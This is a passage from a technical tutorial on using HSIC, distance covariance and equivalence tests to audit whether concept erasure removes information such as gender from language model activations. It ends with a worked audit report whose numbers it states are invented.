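Probes can also fail to learn a pattern that is present in balanced data. Simai and colleagues show this with toxicity in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They applied MiMiC, an invertible transformation that matches the means and covariances of activations from toxic and non-toxic prompts. A probe predicted toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the original activations and 71.3% from the transformed ones. When Simai and colleagues undid the transformation and trained a new probe, accuracy rose to 84.9%. An invertible transformation cannot remove information, so at least 13 points of the apparent drop came from the probe's failure to learn a pattern still present in the transformed activations.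 HSIC has a similar weakness, because such a transformation changes the distances between samples.

A probe adapts to the data and can be much more powerful than HSIC when there are many labelled examples, but its training may fail. HSIC avoids that risk, but its kernel may be insensitive to the dependence that is present. Each method detected something here that the other would easily have missed, so a negative result from one does not make the other unnecessary.

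### How other erasers measure what remains

Akbari and colleagues also use HSIC to train their eraser, Obliviator, but they evaluate it with probes. The training alternates between updating an encoder to reduce HSIC and selecting kernel features that preserve other information without being correlated with the concept. They then train ten probes (three neural networks from different starting points and SVMs with seven different settings) and report the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the majority rate on all three datasets. For activations from BERT models fine-tuned on each dataset's task, the best competing eraser left it 12 to 14 points higher.

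Using several kinds of probe was important. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues trained a deeper encoder in a single step, without the alternating procedure. Neural network probes performed at chance on its output, but an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the dimensions of the same output with their kernel method, neural networks reached a similar accuracy. The concept had therefore been present in the original output, but the first networks had failed to learn it. Anyone using only those networks would have reported complete erasure.

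Akbari and colleagues also measured how well a network with five hidden layers could fit its training labels. Its training accuracy fell nearly to chance as erasure progressed, which they interpret as evidence that the groups' distributions overlap. The argument has some force, because a flexible network can often memorise even random labels. But the erased representation may have very few dimensions. It had only three at one stage of erasing gender, when accuracy was still near 60%. A network of moderate size may be unable to memorise thousands of points in three dimensions, even when the groups differ in fine detail. HSIC and distance covariance work relatively well with so few dimensions, so a permutation test on held-out data would have been informative, but Akbari and colleagues do not report one.

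*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses neural probes for both erasure and evaluation. Its eraser trains a probe, moves each activation in a direction that weakens the probe's prediction, and repeats with new probes. To protect other information, it moves activations only along directions in which similar natural activations vary. The strongest version, MANCE++, first removes differences in group means and the largest differences in covariance.

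Avitan and colleagues measure what remains of a concept by training a new neural network on the edited activations and subtracting the majority rate from its accuracy. They tested gender, sycophancy and safety in 13 language models, for a total of 39 settings with 2,400 test inputs each. When they limited the fall in accuracy on another concept to three percentage points, the network's accuracy averaged 0.0 points above the majority rate after MANCE++ and 4.0 points above it after Obliviator. MANCE++ met the limit in 37 settings, and the network's accuracy was within half a point of the majority rate in 32 of them.

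These results show that MANCE++ greatly reduces what this kind of probe can predict, but they don't show that it leaves nothing to predict. With 2,400 test inputs and balanced groups, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.0 percentage point. The true advantage over the majority rate would have to be about 2.5 points for a single evaluation to detect it with 80% power. So a result within half a point of the majority rate does not rule out an advantage of 1 or 2 points in this setting.

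Avitan and colleagues also choose results in a way that makes the leakage look smaller. The eraser produces a sequence of edited activations, and they report the step whose test accuracy is closest to the majority rate, among those that meet the limit on damage. Suppose the true accuracy is 2 points above the majority rate at each of ten steps. The measured accuracy at any one step would fall within half a point of the majority rate by chance about 6% of the time. If the errors were independent, this would happen for at least one of the ten steps 48% of the time. The real figure is lower because the steps share the same test inputs, but the selection still favours steps where the probe did badly by chance.

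The reported averages are smaller than ordinary chance variation. A probe whose predictions varied but were unrelated to the label would typically differ from the majority rate by about 0.8 points. For limits of three points or more, the average absolute difference for MANCE++ was 0.1 points or less. Selection could explain this, as could probes that predict the majority label for every input. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on a fixed probe procedure and do not guarantee that the concept cannot be recovered.

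HSIC appears as a measure of leftover dependence in the work of Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*. Their eraser computes random features of each activation, finds directions in which the groups' averages differ, and removes those directions. The first-order version uses only the features' means. Higher orders also use covariances and third moments, which are average products of two and three features. On BERT activations for Moji, a dataset of tweets, they report the remaining HSIC relative to its value before any directions were removed:

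| Version | Directions removed | Remaining HSIC | Remaining difference in covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| First order | 1 | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Second order | 3 | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| Third order | 4 | 43.3% | 12.4% |

Mogharabin and colleagues measure HSIC with a new Gaussian kernel on the erased random features, which may partly explain the first-order result. The random features approximate a Gaussian kernel, and HSIC with that original kernel should be close to zero if the groups have equal means on those features. The new kernel responds to more than those means. Akbari and colleagues criticise earlier kernel erasers for the same limitation, that a linear projection in a kernel's feature space protects only against linear probes in that space. The new kernel may not be the whole explanation, because the difference in group means also stayed at 99.8% of its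 original value, and an exact first-order projection would have removed it completely. The estimated direction may have been inaccurate, or the measure may rescale the features.

Even the third-order version leaves clear dependence as measured by HSIC. If chance variation stays the same, reducing HSIC to 43.3% of its original value means that detecting the dependence takes only 2.3 times as many samples. Mogharabin and colleagues used a bootstrap to show that KINDER left less HSIC than each of four other erasers, but this comparison does not test whether the erased activations are independent of the concept.

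The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of measure. KCE, an earlier kernel-based eraser, left 110% of the original HSIC, the worst result of the five methods. When Mogharabin and colleagues instead averaged the remaining differences in moments, KCE left 30% and the best method, KINDER, left 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Training against the test statistic

In several of these studies, the eraser reduces the same quantity, or nearly the same quantity, that the evaluation measures.

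| Eraser | What erasure reduces | How the researchers measure what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simai and colleagues | HSIC with a Gaussian kernel | Several kinds of probe, and HSIC on held-out data |
| Akbari and colleagues | HSIC with a Gaussian kernel | The best of ten neural networks and SVMs |
| Avitan and colleagues | Predictions of neural network probes | A new neural network probe |
| Mogharabin and colleagues | Differences in group moments | HSIC and differences in group moments |

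Held-out data prevent an eraser from passing the test by memorising the labels of its training samples. But the eraser may still find a transformation that makes the chosen statistic small for the whole population while leaving the concept readable in another way. The permutation test would still have the correct false-alarm rate, but training would have steered the activations towards the kinds of dependence that the test detects least well.

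A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Let x be a standard normal variable, and let the probability that C = 1 be (1 + cos ωx)/2. Stripes in which most labels are 1 alternate with stripes in which most are 0, and a larger ω makes the stripes narrower. A probe that predicts the majority label in each stripe is right about 82% of the time at both ω = 3 and ω = 6. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, however, the population HSIC is about 8,000 times smaller at ω = 6 than at ω = 3. An encoder that interleaved the groups more finely could therefore reduce its HSIC penalty by more than 99.9% without making the concept any less predictable.

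Akbari and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that an encoder is deterministic and that merely mixing the samples of two groups may be reversible. The concept disappears only when the two groups' distributions match. Their single-step encoder may have only mixed the groups finely, since it was trained with HSIC and a narrow-kernel SVM could still predict the concept. The nearest-neighbour result on DIAL-MENTION also suggests fine mixing, because such a probe responds to small-scale differences between groups. Neither result proves that training moved the dependence to a finer scale, because the neural networks may just have been difficult to train.

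In the experiments of Simai and colleagues, the HSIC test still often rejected independence after training when given 5,000 tweets. By the earlier approximation, the remaining dependence would show up at nearly seven standard deviations in a batch of 16,384 new tweets from DIAL-MENTION. The eraser trained on batches of that size, so its penalty should have been able to detect it. The dependence may have remained because removing more of it would have damaged the reconstruction too much, or because the eraser had removed more dependence from its training tweets than from new ones. Comparing HSIC on the two sets of tweets would help to tell these explanations apart.

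HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would be a sound training objective if training could bring its population value to zero. In practice, training stops at a small positive value, which is a poor guide to what another method could recover. An evaluation is more convincing when it uses a test the eraser was not trained against, such as HSIC with a much smaller bandwidth, a nearest-neighbour probe or a kernel learned after erasure.

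### HSIC as a score without a null distribution

HSIC can also serve as a score for comparing texts, models or versions of a model, without shuffling the data to estimate what scores chance would produce. The score can be useful if it separates known examples well. But a low score used this way is not a test result and does not show that two variables are independent.

HIDE is a method for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes up. It computes HSIC between the model's activations for the prompt and for its answer, and treats a low value as a sign that the answer has lost its connection to the prompt. This method can miss a false answer that stays close to the prompt. For example, if a user asks why a scientist won a prize that she never won, the model may invent a reason that repeats and elaborates the question. The activations would be strongly related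 even though the answer is false. HIDE could also wrongly flag a correct answer from memory if it has little in common with the wording of the question.

The uncorrected HSIC estimate is biased upward, and the bias is about four times as large with ten pairs of tokens as with 40. Short answers can therefore appear more closely connected to their prompts than long ones, unless the method corrects for the bias or uses a fixed number of tokens. Shuffling the tokens would not give a valid null distribution, because neighbouring tokens are related.

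Split-half dependence applies HSIC to unlearning, where the goal is to make a model behave as though it had never trained on certain texts. It divides those texts into two halves and measures the dependence between the model's responses to them, assuming that training on both halves leaves a shared trace. The score can be low even when the model still has a few passages memorised, because HSIC averages over all pairs. Damage to the model can also produce a low score. If the model gives the same response to every text, HSIC is exactly zero, even if the information is still present in an earlier layer and further training could bring it back.

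The choice of kernel can cause a different kind of false negative when HSIC is a training penalty. A developer of an interpretable language model might reserve some features for named concepts and use the penalty to keep those concepts out of the remaining features. With linear kernels, the penalty is zero whenever the two sets of features are uncorrelated, even if the remaining features include X₁ and X₂ from the running example, whose signs together determine the concept exactly. Later layers could then use this second copy of the concept, which an explanation based only on the named features would leave out.

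## Designing a test whose negative result carries information

An auditor can find out how much a non-rejection is worth by adding a known dependence to real activations and counting how often the tests detect it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the population of inputs and the forms of dependence that matter.
2. Fix the tests, their settings and the level before seeing any result for the real labels.
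3. Plant dependences of those forms, at several strengths, in comparable activations.
4. Measure how often the tests detect each one as the number of samples grows.
5. Run the tests on the real labels, and report the result together with the weakest planted dependence that the tests would have caught.

### Deciding what the tests must detect

The population should be defined specifically enough for someone else to sample from it, such as "English support messages from adult customers, one per author". How the information could do harm determines which forms of dependence to test for. If a simple classifier will use the activations, a difference in group means matters most. A monitoring team also has to consider signals that appear on only a few inputs. After linear erasure, the main concern is any nonlinear dependence that remains.

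The auditor must also say how strong a dependence has to be before it matters. Prediction accuracy is a natural unit, but dependences that allow the same accuracy can differ in how hard they are to detect. Each dependence in the next table would let someone who knew its exact form predict a balanced concept with about 55% accuracy. The table gives the approximate total sample size distance covariance needs to detect each one with 80% power at level 0.05, for activations with 4,096 independent normal coordinates of equal variance.

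| Dependence | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% of the inputs in one group shifted by 5 standard deviations in one coordinate | 3,600 |
| Mean of one coordinate shifted by 0.25 standard deviations | 14,500 |
| Standard deviation of one coordinate 23% higher in one group | 38 million |
| C agrees with the sign of X₁X₂ 55% of the time | 450 million |

A claim that a test "would detect any leak worth 55% accuracy" therefore means little unless it also names the form of the leak.

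The auditor may use planted data to choose a kernel or bandwidth before finalizing the tests, because planting does not use the true pairing of labels and activations.

### Planting a known dependence

Before planting a dependence, the auditor shuffles the real labels, which makes them independent of the activations while preserving the activations' correlations and outliers. Without this step, the test might detect a real dependence and the auditor would mistake it for the planted one. If several samples share an author or template, the shuffle must keep those samples together, as in the real test.

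The auditor can then plant each form as follows:

- **Mean shift.** Choose a direction and move every activation with label 1 along it by a fixed number of standard deviations.
- **Variance change.** In one group, multiply each activation's deviation from the mean along the chosen direction by a constant.
- **The running example.** Leave the activations alone and create new labels from the sign of the product of two centred, uncorrelated components. To weaken the dependence, flip some of the labels at random.
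- **Rare signal.** Apply a large shift to a small random fraction of the activations with label 1.

Distance covariance is more sensitive in high-variance directions, so the auditor should plant signals along both major and minor principal components and choose new directions at random for each trial.

These artificial forms may not resemble the way a model encodes the concept. A more realistic method starts with activations known to depend on the concept, such as those from before erasure. The auditor keeps each true label with probability λ and otherwise replaces it with a random draw from all the labels. This multiplies the difference between the joint distribution and the product distribution by λ, so it multiplies both HSIC and dCov² by λ². To reduce HSIC 84-fold, as the eraser of Simai and colleagues did on one dataset, the auditor would keep about 11% of the labels and redraw the rest.

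All preprocessing must come after planting, because preprocessing can weaken or remove the planted signal. Suppose a shift of ten standard deviations in one coordinate affects 2% of one group. This shift roughly doubles the coordinate's overall variance, so standardising the coordinate halves the squared difference in means. Simai and colleagues rescale every code to length one before computing their HSIC training penalty, so the penalty is unaffected by a concept that changes only the length. Planting a change in length before the rescaling would reveal this.

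Activations are comparable when they come from the same model, layer, token position and kind of text. When auditing an eraser's output, the auditor should plant the signals in that output. Planting a signal before erasure also tests the eraser, so a failure to detect the signal could mean that the eraser removed it.

### Counting detections and planning the sample size

To estimate power, the auditor repeats the whole permutation test on many datasets with a planted dependence and records how often it rejects independence. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) describes this procedure for simulated data. Each estimate applies only to the form and strength of the planted dependence.

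The number of trials limits how much power the auditor can claim for the test. Twenty detections in 20 trials support only a claim of power above 86% at 95% confidence, because a test with 86% power would detect the signal 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To claim power above 80%, the auditor needs 14 detections in 14 trials or 87 in 100. To claim power above 95%, the auditor needs 59 in 59.

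These figures assume independent trials. If the auditor reshuffles the labels and plants a new shift in the same activations each time, the trials are independent given those activations, and the result estimates the test's power on that set. Estimates for smaller samples should use disjoint subsamples where possible. Results from heavily overlapping subsamples are correlated, so the true uncertainty is larger than the binomial calculation gives.

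The auditor should also run some trials with a planted strength of zero. The test should reject independence in about 5% of them. This check can reveal programming errors but not a grouping in the data that the auditor overlooked, because shuffling the labels has already made them exchangeable.

An auditor can use a few detection rates to plan the sample size. For a fixed kernel and a weak dependence, the expected statistic, measured in standard deviations of its null distribution, grows in proportion to n. If the null distribution is roughly normal, a detection rate of 30% at level 0.05 corresponds to an expected statistic of about 1.12, and a rate of 80% corresponds to about 2.49. An auditor who detects a planted signal 30% of the time with 2,000 samples therefore needs about 2,000 × 2.49/1.12, or 4,400 samples, to detect it 80% of the time. Halving a mean shift quadruples the required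 sample. When a few directions dominate the activations, the null distribution may be skewed, so the auditor should confirm the planned sample size by running trials with a planted signal at that size.

If the auditor measures the strength of a dependence by HSIC itself, a permutation test with bounded kernels reliably detects every dependence whose √HSIC is above a threshold of a constant divided by √n. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) studies this threshold, and *Differentially Private Joint Independence Test* (2025) extends such results to several variables and to the ordinary test without privacy protection. This guarantee does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because a dependence that is strong by another measure can have an HSIC too small for the guarantee to cover.

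### Reversing the burden of proof

Power describes how a test would behave over many samples. An auditor may instead want to know how strong a dependence the observed data still allow. *Equivalence testing* addresses this by making a meaningful dependence the null hypothesis. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) traces the method to drug research, where a company must show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

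The auditor chooses a tolerated amount of dependence, the *margin*, and tests the null hypothesis that the true dependence is at least that large. The auditor rejects it only if a 95% upper confidence bound on the dependence lies below the margin. A small sample gives a high bound, so a developer can no longer improve the chance of passing by collecting too little data.

The margin must be greater than zero, because no finite sample can exclude every tiny dependence. Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, argue that exact independence is rarely plausible in practice and that the useful question is whether the dependence is large enough to matter. With enough data, an ordinary test will reject independence even when the dependence is negligible.

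**Normal approximation.** When X and C are dependent, the unbiased HSIC estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so adding 1.645 standard errors to it gives an approximate 95% upper bound. *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function* (Chen, Meintanis and Zhu, 2021) bases an equivalence test on this approximation. The standard error comes from leaving out one sample at a time, and the margin comes from computing the statistic for a benchmark dependence of known strength. This is a sensible way to choose a margin, and planted data provide the benchmark. However, the paper's simulations used a benchmark correlation of 0.8 between matching coordinates, with 100 to 300 samples and at most six coordinates per variable. An auditor would usually want to exclude much weaker dependence in many more dimensions.

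The approximation is least reliable in that setting. As HSIC approaches zero, the distribution of the estimate is no longer normal, and the estimated standard error can be too small. Liu and Gandy found that normal-based tests of this kind declared equivalence too often when the margin was small. The same happened in an experiment with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where one group contained only ones and the other was a mixture of ones and threes, much like a signal that appears on only some inputs.

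**Bootstrap bound.** Liu and Gandy also propose a more cautious test, which kept its error rate under control in those experiments. It applies to a binary concept and uses the fact that MMD obeys the triangle inequality. The true MMD between the groups is at most the observed MMD plus the distance of each sample from its own population. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the uncorrected MMD between the two groups.
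2. Resample each group with replacement and compute the MMD between the resample and the original sample. Add the two values.
3. Repeat the second step many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums.
4. Add this percentile to the observed MMD to obtain the upper bound.

The bound covers every form of dependence, but it is very loose in high dimensions. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates and the kernel is Gaussian with the median bandwidth. Even if the groups are identical, it takes about 124,000 samples for the bound to exclude the MMD that a one-standard-deviation shift in one coordinate would produce. An ordinary permutation test can detect that shift with about 900. It needs fewer samples because shuffling cancels the upward bias of the uncorrected MMD, whereas the triangle inequality used in the bound adds two more error terms of similar size.

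Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the margin so that the test has a desired power when the groups are identical. This shows which differences a sample can rule out, but it also gives smaller samples a wider margin. An auditor should use the method to plan the sample size, and decide on other grounds how large a difference is tolerable.

Dette and Kroll compute an upper confidence bound on the distance correlation without estimating a standard error. They recompute the distance correlation on the first 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the sample, and combine the changes into a single measure of variability, V. The 95% upper confidence bound is the full-sample estimate plus 9.89V. The multiplier is large because V is itself random. The method allows for dependence between neighbouring samples, which suits activations along a long text, provided that this dependence fades quickly enough and the distribution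 stays the same. In their simulations, showing that the distance correlation was below a threshold took larger samples than showing that it was above one.

Their "distance correlation" is dCor² in the notation used here, and they use the uncorrected estimate. With 10,000 samples and 4,096 independent coordinates, that estimate averages about 0.008 when the activations are independent of a balanced concept. If the concept shifts one coordinate by one standard deviation, the population value is only about 0.004. The upper bound would therefore almost never rule out such a shift, even if the activations were independent of the concept.

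An auditor can get a much tighter bound by considering one form of dependence at a time. The auditor plants that form of dependence at several strengths, simulates the statistic many times at each strength, and finds its 5th percentile. If the observed statistic is below that percentile, the auditor can exclude that strength at 95% confidence. With 4,096 independent coordinates, about 900 samples give an 80% chance of excluding a one-standard-deviation shift in one coordinate when the groups have identical distributions. The bound is valid only if any dependence has the planted form, an assumption the bootstrap bound doesn't need.

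This kind of bound also answers Greenland and colleagues' objection that power doesn't depend on the observed data. Two audits with the same power but p-values of 0.06 and 0.60 would both fail to reject independence at level 0.05, but the first would give a weaker bound.

Suppose an auditor runs an equivalence test on each of 32 layers and claims that all of them are below the margin only if every layer passes at level 0.05. This needs no Bonferroni correction. If even one layer exceeds the margin, it passes at most 5% of the time, so the auditor makes a false claim at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every layer to pass lowers power. If each layer has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all 32 pass less than 0.1% of the time. *Testing for practically significant dependencies in high dimensions* (2022) considers the opposite question, whether the largest of many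 pairwise dependences exceeds a threshold.

### What a bound on HSIC means

Suppose an auditor has shown that HSIC is at most 0.0001. The definition of HSIC turns this into a statement about probes. For functions f and g in the two kernels' feature spaces, Xu and colleagues write the covariance between f(X) and g(C) as ⟨f, Σg⟩, where Σ is the cross-covariance operator. Since HSIC is the sum of the squared singular values of Σ,

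|Cov(f(X), g(C))| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖g‖ √HSIC

So an HSIC of 0.0001 limits the covariance to 0.01 for functions of norm one. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) prints the inequality without the square root, although it defines HSIC as the squared norm. That version would give a limit of 0.0001, which is 100 times too small.

For a balanced binary concept with a delta kernel, the bound implies that a probe f's average scores for the two groups differ by at most 0.028‖f‖, so the bound is informative only if the probe's norm is small. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, the probe's score can change by at most ‖f‖|x − x′|/σ between activations x and x′. For 4,096 coordinates with variance 1, the median distance between activations is about 90. If σ is set to that distance, a probe whose score rises from 0 to 1 when one coordinate changes by one standard deviation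 must have a norm of at least 90. The bound then allows a difference of about 2.6 between the groups, which excludes nothing because the scores differ by at most 1. The bound doesn't cover a classifier that jumps abruptly from 0 to 1, because such a function is not in the kernel's feature space.

In this setting, a mean shift of 3.3 standard deviations in a single coordinate also gives an HSIC of about 0.0001, and a linear probe could then predict the concept with 95% accuracy. So the concept could leak almost completely even when HSIC is at most 0.0001.

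The same number means something very different in one dimension. Kalinke and Szabó (2024), in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels*, give a formula for the HSIC of normal variables with Gaussian kernels. For two single variables with variance 1, correlation ρ and bandwidth √2, it becomes

HSIC = 1/2 + 1/√(4 − ρ²) − 4/√(16 − ρ²)

For small ρ this is about ρ²/32, so an HSIC of 0.0001 corresponds to a correlation of 0.06. An auditor should therefore set the margin to the HSIC of the weakest planted dependence that matters, computed with the same kernel on the same kind of activations, and never choose a margin because it looks small.

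Establishing even a small bound takes a lot of data. Kalinke and Szabó prove that no method can estimate √HSIC with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many samples, and an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 times a constant that depends on the kernels and the dimension. A guarantee that holds for every distribution takes even more data. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) restates such a guarantee, a deviation bound by Gretton and colleagues for suitably bounded kernels. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of about 0.045. Reducing that to 0.0001 would take about two billion samples.

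An auditor can avoid interpreting absolute HSIC values by comparing the real concept with an artificial one. *A low variance consistent test of relative dependency* (2014) compares the HSIC between one variable and each of two others. The auditor could create a second set of labels with a known dependence on the activations, set at the most they would tolerate, and test whether the real labels have a smaller HSIC with the activations. This test also relies on a normal approximation, so the auditor should check its error rate with planted labels whose dependence equals the tolerated amount.

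### A complete report on a binary concept

All the numbers in this example are invented. They roughly follow the earlier approximations for 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, and real activations would give different numbers.

A company has erased author gender from the activations it stores for customer support messages. An auditor collects one message from each of 20,000 women and 20,000 men whose messages the company did not use to fit the eraser, and takes the layer 16 activation at each message's last token. The auditor chooses three permutation tests in advance, with 999 shuffles each: distance covariance on standardised activations, marginal distance covariance, and HSIC with a squared inner product. Each test uses the Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.05/3.

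Before running the tests on the real labels, the auditor plants four forms of dependence in randomly chosen coordinates and runs 100 trials at each strength. A trial counts as a detection if at least one test rejects independence.

| Planted dependence | Too weak to detect reliably | Weakest strength detected reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean of one coordinate | 0.15 standard deviations: 68 of 100 | 0.20 standard deviations: 99 of 100 |
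| Difference in the variance of one coordinate, relative to its average | 40%: 46 of 100 | 60%: 99 of 100 |
| Gender agrees with the sign of a product of two coordinates | 90% of the time: 67 of 100 | Always: 97 of 100 |
| Shift of ten standard deviations in one coordinate for some messages by women | 2% of messages: 58 of 100 | 5% of messages: 100 of 100 |

The auditor then runs the tests on the real labels and writes:

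> The audit tested the erased last-token activations at layer 16 on English support messages from adult customers, one per author. The company submitted one version of its eraser. None of the three tests rejected independence between the activations and author gender, but this does not show that they are independent. The p-values were 0.31 for distance covariance, 0.12 for marginal distance covariance and 0.44 for HSIC, against a threshold of 0.0167. At 95% confidence, the tests had more than 80% power against each dependence in the last column of the table. They did not reliably detect a dependence in which gender agreed with the sign of a product of two coordinates 90% of the time. The data exclude a mean shift above 0.14 standard deviations in one coordinate, a variance difference above 48%, and agreement with the sign of a product above 84%. Each bound holds separately at 95% confidence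 and assumes that the dependence has that form. A bootstrap bound without this assumption limits the MMD to 0.015, which still allows a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in one coordinate. The audit did not test other layers or token positions, and it did not measure power against combinations of three or more coordinates or against signals in fewer than 2% of one group's messages.

The third row of the table would matter most to a reader worried about nonlinear leakage. Even with 40,000 authors, the tests reliably detected a product of two coordinates only when it completely determined gender, which a reader couldn't infer from the HSIC p-value of 0.44.

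The auditor should publish the planting code and, where privacy allows, the activations. If someone later suggests another way the eraser might have left information about gender, they can plant that dependence in the same activations and check whether the original tests would have detected it.
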